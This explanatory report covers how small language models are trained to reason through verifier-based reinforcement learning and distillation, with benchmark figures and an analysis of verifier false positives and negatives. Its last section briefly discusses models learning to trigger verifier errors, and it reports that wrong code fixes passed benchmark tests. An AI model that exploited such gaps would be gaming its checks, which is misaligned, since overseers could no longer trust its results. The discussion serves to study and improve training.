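# Training small language models to reason: reinforcement learning with a verifier and distillation from larger models

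## Models, training signals and measures

A small language model is a text-generating AI system small enough to run on ordinary hardware such as a laptop. Small models usually do worse than large ones on problems that take several steps of reasoning in mathematics, programming or science. Two kinds of further training narrow the gap. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns from a stronger model. Developers often combine the two.

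Researchers have not agreed on a maximum size for a small model. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) cites published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and definitions based on whether a model runs fast enough on consumer hardware. In this report, "small" means about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, because work on reasoning often includes 14-billion-parameter models.

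The main attraction of a small model is that it takes fewer resources to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times fewer resources than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and arithmetic operations. The paper argues for small models, so its estimate may favour them, but they almost certainly do use less, because fewer parameters mean fewer operations for every word. Some of that saving is lost if a small model needs pages of working to reach an answer.

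Small models can also run on the device that holds the data. *lm-Meter* (2025) argues that this protects privacy, because health records, financial data and company secrets need not leave the device. A local model also works without a network connection.

It is less clear how much work a local model can take over. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million chat and reasoning queries, and report that such models can handle 88.7% of them. That figure appears to come from picking the best local model for each query, which nobody can do perfectly in advance. Single models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored much lower on average, at 49.6% with 4 billion parameters, 57.5% with 8 billion and 60.0% with 14 billion.

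### Base models, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine the probabilities.

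In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token across a very large collection of text. A base model has been pretrained but not fine-tuned for any task. It continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. After a maths problem, for example, it might produce a solution or another maths problem.

Prompting and fine-tuning are two ways to make a trained language model more useful. Prompting puts instructions or worked examples into the input and leaves the parameters unchanged, so the same model can switch tasks with the next prompt. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen material and changes the parameters, so the effect remains when the prompt is gone. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, for example, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on written solutions by minimising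 the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the solution. Reducing the loss therefore raises the probability that the model writes that solution.

### One problem, several attempts

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a solved problem with its intermediate steps, which leads the model to write out steps of its own. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model was asked how many apples were left, after a solved problem about tennis balls. When the solved problem showed only its answer, the model replied 27. When it also showed the intermediate steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. More recent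 models often need no worked example. The AIME prompt in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), for instance, begins "Please reason step by step".

A model's solution trace is the full text it writes on the way to an answer, including the steps. The steps matter because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so once it has written "3", it only has to add 6. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for why the steps help, using large models. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the working, which gave it extra computation but no content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly. Fine-tuned models also depend on the steps. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its accuracy on school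 maths problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Suppose a developer wants to train a small model, called the student, on the apple problem. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt produces different attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. One rollout might go as above and end in 9. Another might add 20 instead of subtracting it, writing 23 + 20 = 43 and then 43 + 6 = 49.

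A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an attempt is correct. The rule-based program in *Heimdall* (2025) compares the final answer with a reference answer and outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. So the first rollout gets 1 and the second gets 0. A rollout that reached 3 and then squared it would also end in 9, and would also get 1. For programming problems the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, small checks that run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs. (In older papers the word can mean something else: the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues is a trained model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct.)

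The last participant is the teacher, usually a stronger model, which supplies either text to imitate or an opinion on the student's text.

### Three training signals

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes its own solution, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and the developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce it token by token. (In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model in training, and "off-policy" means that another source wrote the text.) The student gets a training signal from every token, but no practice at recovering from a mistake such as 23 + 20 = 43, because the teacher's solution doesn't contain it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token, roughly by how much more or less likely the teacher was than the student to write that token at that point. The plus sign in 23 + 20 scores badly, but the 43 and the 49 score well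 because they are the right sums given the plus sign. Reinforcement learning with a verifier also uses the student's own attempt, but the only signal is the verdict at the end, which here is a 0 for the whole attempt. The verdict directly measures whether the answer is right, which the teacher's scores do only indirectly, but it doesn't show whether the mistake was in the choice of operation or in the arithmetic.

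| Method | Who writes the attempt | Feedback | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Every token | Solutions written by the teacher |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | The teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Student | Once per attempt | Problems with checkable answers |

The odd-looking good score for 49 resembles a real example in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an AI company. A teacher model scored a 4-billion-parameter student's response to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but gave the wrong final answer no penalty because it was predictable from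 the preceding tokens.

Each signal has a known weakness. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that fixed teacher solutions offer no direct guidance in many of the situations a student reaches, and that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it continues from a student's mistake. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, uses the verdict to give every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. In the failed apple rollout, the harmless "23" would get as much blame as the plus sign.

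### pass@1 and pass@k

A model's attempts at the same problem vary, so its score on that problem is a probability. pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is correct. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and it can be much higher than pass@1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

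The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k from those n would include a success. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. So for each problem

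pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the reported score is the average over all problems. Take n = 10 attempts with c = 2 correct, and k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.2. If fewer than k attempts failed, every selection includes a success and the estimate is 1.

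Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from the measured pass@1, here as 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.672, gives a biased result that is too low on average. The bias arises because the formula allows the same failed attempt to be drawn more than once.

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who asks a model once and takes the reply. A user benefits from pass@k only if they have some way to recognise a good attempt among the k, such as unit tests for a program. The best temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, also differs between the two measures. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found the best value to be 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety helps. Researchers also use pass@k in arguing over whether training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, though they dispute what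 the measure shows.

### The benchmarks

Five sets of test problems come up again and again in this research.

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems, of which about 1,000 are for testing. Cobbe and colleagues, who created it, say the problems take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.
- MATH-500 is harder. It comes from the 12,500 high-school competition problems that *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced, which span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved most of the original test problems into their training data and kept 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. Those 500 became the benchmark.
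- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour exam of 15 problems for students who did well in an earlier contest. The median entrant in 2024 to 2026 solved five or six. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it and guessing hardly helps. There were two versions of the exam in each of those years, making 30 problems a year. One problem is then worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in AIME scores need care.
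- LiveCodeBench tests programming. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's hidden tests. Each problem carries its release date, so evaluators can restrict a test to problems that appeared after a model's training data ended. That guards against contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. Version 6, which *USA* (2026), a paper on distilling language agents, uses for evaluation, has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025.
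- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each offers four choices, so random guessing scores 25%.

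## Small models without fine-tuning against large prompted models

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting appeared to work only for very large models. Wei and colleagues tested models of many sizes on GSM8K, and the small ones did worse when they wrote out their steps than when they answered directly.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
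| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues describe the small models' steps as "fluent but illogical". These models were also weak at arithmetic, and they often repeated themselves or produced reasoning that never reached a final answer. Even mid-sized models misread simple problems. Asked how many 6-inch pieces come from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version first converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

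Wei and colleagues put the threshold for any benefit from chain-of-thought prompting at roughly 100 billion parameters, but size wasn't the only factor in their own results. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score, while a 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model only went from 5.7% to 8.2%.

Cobbe and colleagues had already found a way for a smaller model to match a larger one, though it involved fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K's written solutions, had it write 100 new solutions to each training problem, and marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier selected the one it scored highest. This helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in size, so a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier roughly matched a fine-tuned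 175-billion-parameter model without one.

However, 100 attempts from the 6-billion-parameter model take over three times as much computation as one attempt from the larger model, before counting the verifier. This is because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Progress since then has been much faster than the early trend suggested. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K with fine-tuning alone. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a verifier, and 68.2% without the verifier. That model had learned from Python solutions written by GPT-3.5. The smallest base model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), with 0.6 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, scores 59.6% with four worked examples in its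 prompt, slightly more than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored with eight.

### Does chain-of-thought still favour large models?

The original comparison has become harder to repeat because many models now write out their steps without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) studied 29 instruction-tuned models (models fine-tuned to follow requests) of up to 35 billion parameters. When told to give only the final answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and most of those longer replies contained reasoning steps.

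Ariel and colleagues forced models to answer directly by writing the start of the reply themselves and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. On the MATH-500 questions where models had written long replies when asked for a direct answer, accuracy was 17.7% with the forced answer, 38.0% with those long replies and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. Comparing chain-of-thought only with the ordinary request for a direct answer would therefore have missed most of the benefit of writing out steps.

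The choice of baseline also affects whether larger models appear to gain more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, they gained more in seven of the eight model series with several sizes when measured against the requested answer, but in only four when measured against the forced answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, the counts were six and eight. On all three main benchmarks, models with higher forced-answer accuracy gained more. A small model can now have high forced-answer accuracy, which the small models of 2022 did not.

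### Scores of current base models

Comparing base models from one family under the same prompts shows the effect of size most clearly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the source of the GSM8K and MATH scores below, used four worked examples for every model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the AIME 2024 scores, used no examples and averaged ten attempts per problem.

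| Qwen3 base model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 59.6% | 32.4% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 75.4% | 43.5% | 5.7% |
| 4 billion | 87.8% | 54.1% | 11.0% |
| 8 billion | 89.8% | 60.8% | 12.0% |
| 14 billion | 92.5% | 62.0% | 14.7% |
| 32 billion | 93.4% | 61.6% | – |
| 235 billion | 94.4% | 71.8% | – |

On school maths, small models with at least 4 billion parameters nearly match the large models, partly because there is little room left to improve. The gap is wider on MATH, where the 8-billion-parameter model trails the largest model by 11 points and the smallest trails the largest by 39. All the small base models still do poorly on AIME. The 14-billion-parameter model solves the equivalent of about two problems per exam, less than half as many as the median human entrant.

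On a hard enough test, models of different sizes score the same because they all fail. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all averaged 0.0% on the very difficult tasks of the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks in 14 languages.

Scores drop less with size in a newer family. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes three base models that the French company Mistral made by cutting down a 24-billion-parameter model and training the smaller versions to imitate a teacher model's token probabilities. They score 60.1% on MATH with 3 billion parameters, 62.6% with 8 billion and 67.6% with 14 billion. All three beat the original 24-billion-parameter model, which scores 55.8%.

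Comparing scores across studies is risky. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scores 54.1% on MATH in Alibaba's evaluation and 40.5% in Mistral's, which gave the model two worked examples. Ren and colleagues gave it none, allowed very long answers, and measured 70.8% on the MATH-500 subset. This 30-point range is as large as the gap between the 0.6- and 14-billion-parameter models in the table.

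### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

An even bigger problem is that many comparisons mix models at different stages of training. Some are base models, some are instruction-tuned, and some are reasoning-trained, meaning that developers have trained them further to write long solution traces, usually with reinforcement learning, distillation or both. Developers often release all three versions under nearly the same name, as with each size of Ministral 3.

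*From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 10.8% for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 11.2% for its instruction-tuned version, and 70.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller but reasoning-trained model from the next generation. Instruction tuning helped the 7-billion-parameter model much more on the easier MATH-500, where it raised the score from 44.8% to 72.0%.

When a small model is reported to beat a large one, often only the small model has been trained to reason. For example, small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 outscored GPT-4o on competition maths. Such results are much better evidence of what the training does than of what small models can do before it.

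### Repeated sampling

A small base model falls short partly because it solves some problems on only a fraction of its attempts. If it solves a given problem 10% of the time, the probability that at least one of 22 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from a range of models. Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems in one attempt. In 10,000 attempts, it reached the right answer at least once on 57% of those problems.

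Some of those successes must be luck. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, and a program guessing at random among 1,000 possible answers would almost certainly get the right one at least once in 10,000 tries. Luck seems to matter less for stronger models. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama 3 8B Instruct reached the right answer on GSM8K, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

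This suggests that much of the gap on moderately hard problems comes from small models being less reliable. It is harder to draw this conclusion for the hardest problems, because a measured score of 0.0% could mean that the model succeeds too rarely for a few more attempts to reveal it, or that it cannot solve them at all.

A hundred attempts take about a hundred times the computation of one, although they can run in parallel, so the user need not wait a hundred times as long. But each attempt from a small model takes relatively little computation. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so one attempt from it takes as much arithmetic as about 13 attempts of the same length from the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

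Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison between two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, giving each the same total computation. The 8-billion-parameter model found a correct answer to more of the GSM8K and MATH problems than the 70-billion-parameter model, but the larger model almost always did better on competition programming.

### Choosing among the attempts

Repeated sampling helps only if someone can pick out a correct attempt, and a user with an ordinary maths question has no unit tests or reference answer to check attempts against.

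*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options, including a majority vote over the final answers. This works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, which can happen even if most attempts fail, because the wrong answers may be scattered. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the right answer. If 10% are right and 30% give the same wrong answer because of a shared misreading, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

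Another option is to score every attempt with a trained model and return the one with the highest score, but more attempts include more wrong solutions that happen to score well. Cobbe and colleagues saw this with their 6-billion-parameter verifier, whose benefit grew up to 400 attempts per problem and then shrank. Hariri and colleagues cite later work with the same pattern, and point out that an incomplete checking program also accepts more wrong answers as the number of attempts grows.

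Selecting a correct solution is especially hard when correct solutions are rare, even with a fairly good scorer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and a scorer accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the scorer accepts the 10 correct solutions and about 50 wrong ones, so a random pick from those it accepts is right about one time in six. Ke, Jiao and colleagues note in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) that judging the quality of reasoning is difficult even for people.

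Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from about 83% to over 98%. Majority voting and trained scorers barely improved with the extra attempts, and the best of them still selected a correct answer on only about 41% of problems. A user without a reliable verifier therefore can't use most of the gain from repeated sampling.

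### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes using the model's own probabilities as a guide instead of a verifier. The theory is that a base model tends to give good solutions a higher probability than bad ones, even if it rarely writes them.

The probability p(x) of a complete attempt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du sample attempts in proportion to p(x)^α, with α = 4, which makes likely attempts much more common relative to unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, which has probability 0.4 and leads to one solution, or step B, which has probability 0.6 and leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Raising whole solutions to the fourth power gives A's solution a weight of 0.4^4 = 0.0256 and B's three solutions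 a combined weight of 3 × 0.2^4 = 0.0048, so the sampler picks A 84% of the time. Lowering the temperature sharpens the first choice on its own, comparing 0.4^4 with 0.6^4, and so picks A 16% of the time. Sharpening whole solutions therefore favours a step that leads to a likelier solution, even if another step is more probable on its own.

There are too many possible attempts to compute the weight of each, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution by repeatedly revising the text. Their algorithm picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The algorithm then keeps either the old or the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely each is under the sharpened distribution. It repeats these steps as the text grows.

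With the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% reached by a copy trained with GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't require revisions. With revisions, the model generated about nine times as many tokens as with ordinary sampling. That is still far fewer than 10,000 attempts would take, and the user gets a single answer. The method can't help when the model assigns the highest probability to a wrong solution. This model's MATH-500 scores may also be inflated because its pretraining data included some of the problems.

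### Size and training data

Today's small base models perform much better than those of 2022, apparently mainly because of their pretraining data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a second stage of pretraining on about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, mathematics, programming, reasoning and synthetic text. Older Qwen models generated some of the synthetic text, including textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code. A base model trained this way has already seen many worked solutions, so "base" no longer means trained only on ordinary human writing. However, Alibaba's researchers did not report results without that stage, and they changed the architecture and the total amount of text at the same time.

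*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it reports results for 17 existing base models, mostly of 1 to 3 billion parameters, on the same tests. Scores on GSM8K ranged from 2.6% to 81.7%, and size explains little of the variation. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored lowest, while MobileLLM-R1, which is slightly smaller and geared towards maths and code, scored 68.3%. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 28.2%. Newer models don't always score higher either. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters scored 69.8%, below the 76.0% of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion.

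Luo and colleagues also trained a model from scratch. It has nearly the same architecture as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, but they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of mostly open data, compared with 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. It scored 59.7% on GSM8K, 16 points lower than Qwen3. Model size can hardly explain the gap. The amount and choice of training text may not explain all of it, because the training procedure also differed.

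To choose their data, the same researchers continued training copies of one 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different samples of text, with the same training schedule, so that only the text varied. Training on a set of mathematical web pages gave especially good results on both maths and general tests, and training on the best-rated part of one large web collection gave clearly better results than training on the rest of it.

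Model size also affects scores. The Qwen3 models all went through the same stages of pretraining, and the 14-billion-parameter model scores 33 points higher than the 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and 30 points higher on MATH. Size may matter most for remembering facts. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the Ministral 3 base models score 59.2%, 68.1% and 74.9%, from smallest to largest, and their 24-billion-parameter parent scores 79.3%. The smallest model is 20 points behind its parent on TriviaQA but 4 points ahead on MATH. The training text could explain the lead on MATH, as could the choice of teacher, since Mistral found that pretraining works better when the teacher has been fine-tuned.

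## How a verifier turns an answer into a reward

Each training problem comes with a reference answer or a set of tests. The verifier uses these to check the model's attempt and assigns a numerical reward, usually 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails.

### Checking an answer and a program

Suppose the reference answer to a probability problem is 1/2, and the model ends its solution with 0.5. The prompt normally includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box, so the verifier extracts the contents of the box and ignores the rest of the solution. It then tidies the answer, for example by removing spaces, and compares it with the reference.

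Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers for mathematics, one of which compares answers in three stages. It first compares them character by character, so "0.5" doesn't match "1/2". It then compares them as numbers and accepts a difference of up to one part in 10,000, so it returns 1 for this pair. For answers with variables, such as x(x + 1) and x² + x, it uses a computer algebra program to test whether the two are equivalent. Such programs can crash or run for a very long time, so Xin ran each check as a separate process with a five-second limit.

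Now suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. The verifier runs the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, because the code might never finish or might delete files. It calls the function on a list such as [3, 8, 5] and checks that the result is 8. The reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. A program that starts from 0 and keeps any larger number it finds would pass this test, but it would return 0 instead of −2 for [−4, −2]. The verifier catches this error only if the tests include a list with only negative numbers.

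Some developers give partial credit. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) gave a reward of 0.1 to programs that ran but produced the wrong answer.

### Models as verifiers

Rule-based checkers fail when a correct answer can be written in too many forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigonometry problem with the reference answer π/4. The model answered 45°, the same angle, but a rule-based checker rejected it. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model correctly judged the two answers equivalent when prompted to compare them.

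Running a model on every attempt takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model checked only the answers that the rules had rejected. The base model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks after training with the hybrid, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone. Training took about a quarter longer with the hybrid. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

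Some requests have no reference answer. A user might ask for a friendly reply of under 100 words that mentions a certain product. A short program can count the words and look for the product's name, but it can't judge the tone. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of checking such instructions: with code alone, with the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ alone, and with code for length, format and keywords and QwQ for everything else.

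Each verifier first picked the better of two replies. Each was then used to train Tülu 3 SFT, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and the trained model was tested on the instruction-following benchmarks IFEval and CFBench.

| Verifier | Right picks, rules that code can check | Right picks, rules that need judgement | IFEval after training | CFBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
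| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Model only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Code and model | 61.3% | 48.1% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

The picks can be right less than half the time, presumably because a tie counts as a failure. Before this training, the model scored 68.4% on IFEval and 63.0% on CFBench, so training with code alone made it worse on CFBench. About 78% of the requirements in the training data needed judgement to assess, and the code did not check them.

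The choice of judge also affected the IFEval score, which dropped to 76.9% when Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model without reasoning training. But QwQ took up about 80% of each training step's time, even on eight GPUs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate QwQ's verdicts. It needed only one GPU, and using it as the judge gave an IFEval score of 80.0%.

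A model can also judge a maths solution without a reference answer, which lets developers train on problems whose answers they don't have. Shen and colleagues show the judge a problem and the student's solution, and ask whether the solution is correct. They compute the reward from the probabilities that the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. In the simplest version, the reward is

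p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.75. Rewards below a chosen threshold become 0. The judge never has to write out any reasoning, which keeps the check cheap. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the signal was right for 88% of the GSM8K solutions they tested.

Shen and colleagues then combined judged problems with problems that had known answers. Compared with using known answers alone, this raised the maths scores of models with under 1 billion parameters by 5 to 10 points, and those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model by about 1.5. The approach is appealing largely because problems without answers are much more plentiful. For school maths, they had about 7,400 GSM8K problems with answers and a pool of 385,500 without.

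### False negatives and false positives

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative), like the 45° above, or accept a wrong one (a false positive), like the faulty program that passes a weak test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a right answer with wrong reasoning is also a false positive if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning.

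Rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues ran three of them on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 5% to 22% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the problem set. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

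Many of these rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, and the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. Xin also found that the three-stage checker wrongly accepts every answer that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, because it counts 10,001 as close enough to 10,000.

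Unit tests tend to accept some wrong code, because a few tests can't cover every case. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests.

Model-based verifiers also tend to accept too many wrong answers. Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. One maths reward model in the survey erred in the other direction, accepting only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

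### The same verifier with a weak and a strong model

The effect of these errors depends partly on how good the model in training is, and the same verifier misleads a weak model more than a strong one. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If a weak model makes 1,000 attempts and gets 100 right, the verifier rewards 80 of the right attempts and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 80 of the 125 rewards, or 64%, are deserved. A stronger model that gets 500 right receives 400 deserved rewards and 25 undeserved ones, so 94% are deserved.

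The verifier's rejections are more reliable for the weak model. Of the 875 attempts it rejects from that model, 855 (98%) are wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this kind of asymmetry to argue that training should not treat acceptances and rejections as equally reliable. For all three types of verifier it tested, a substantial share of the accepted answers were wrong.

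The contrast is greater when training compares several attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does. Suppose each model makes eight attempts per problem and all problems are equally hard. Each attempt by the weak model has an 8% chance of being right and earning a reward, and an 87.5% chance of earning nothing. The chance that no right attempt earns a reward is 0.92^8, or 51%, and the chance that no attempt at all earns one is 0.875^8, or 34%. The difference, 17%, is the share of problems on which only wrong attempts earn rewards. For the stronger model, that share is about 0.5%.

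Even so, the weak model can learn from this verifier. A right attempt earns a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, and this difference of 0.75 doesn't depend on how often the model is right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls the difference J, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Its theory predicts that a model improves if J is positive, makes no progress if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with random errors matched these predictions.

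### What errors do to training

Studies disagree about how much verifier errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts research in which reinforcement learning tolerates false positives with research in which it amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

It can't learn to trigger random errors. Lv and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. It still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was still 0.4, so tolerance also depends on the model. (Some Qwen models even improve with entirely random rewards.)

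False negatives mostly slow training down. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts while they trained two 7-billion-parameter models. At one point early in training, the checker rejected every attempt on 50% of problems, although every attempt was actually wrong on only 35%. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward, so these errors kept the model from learning from some of its rare successes on hard problems.

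A model can also learn to avoid false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used deliberately faulty verifiers to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and finished with nearly normal accuracy.

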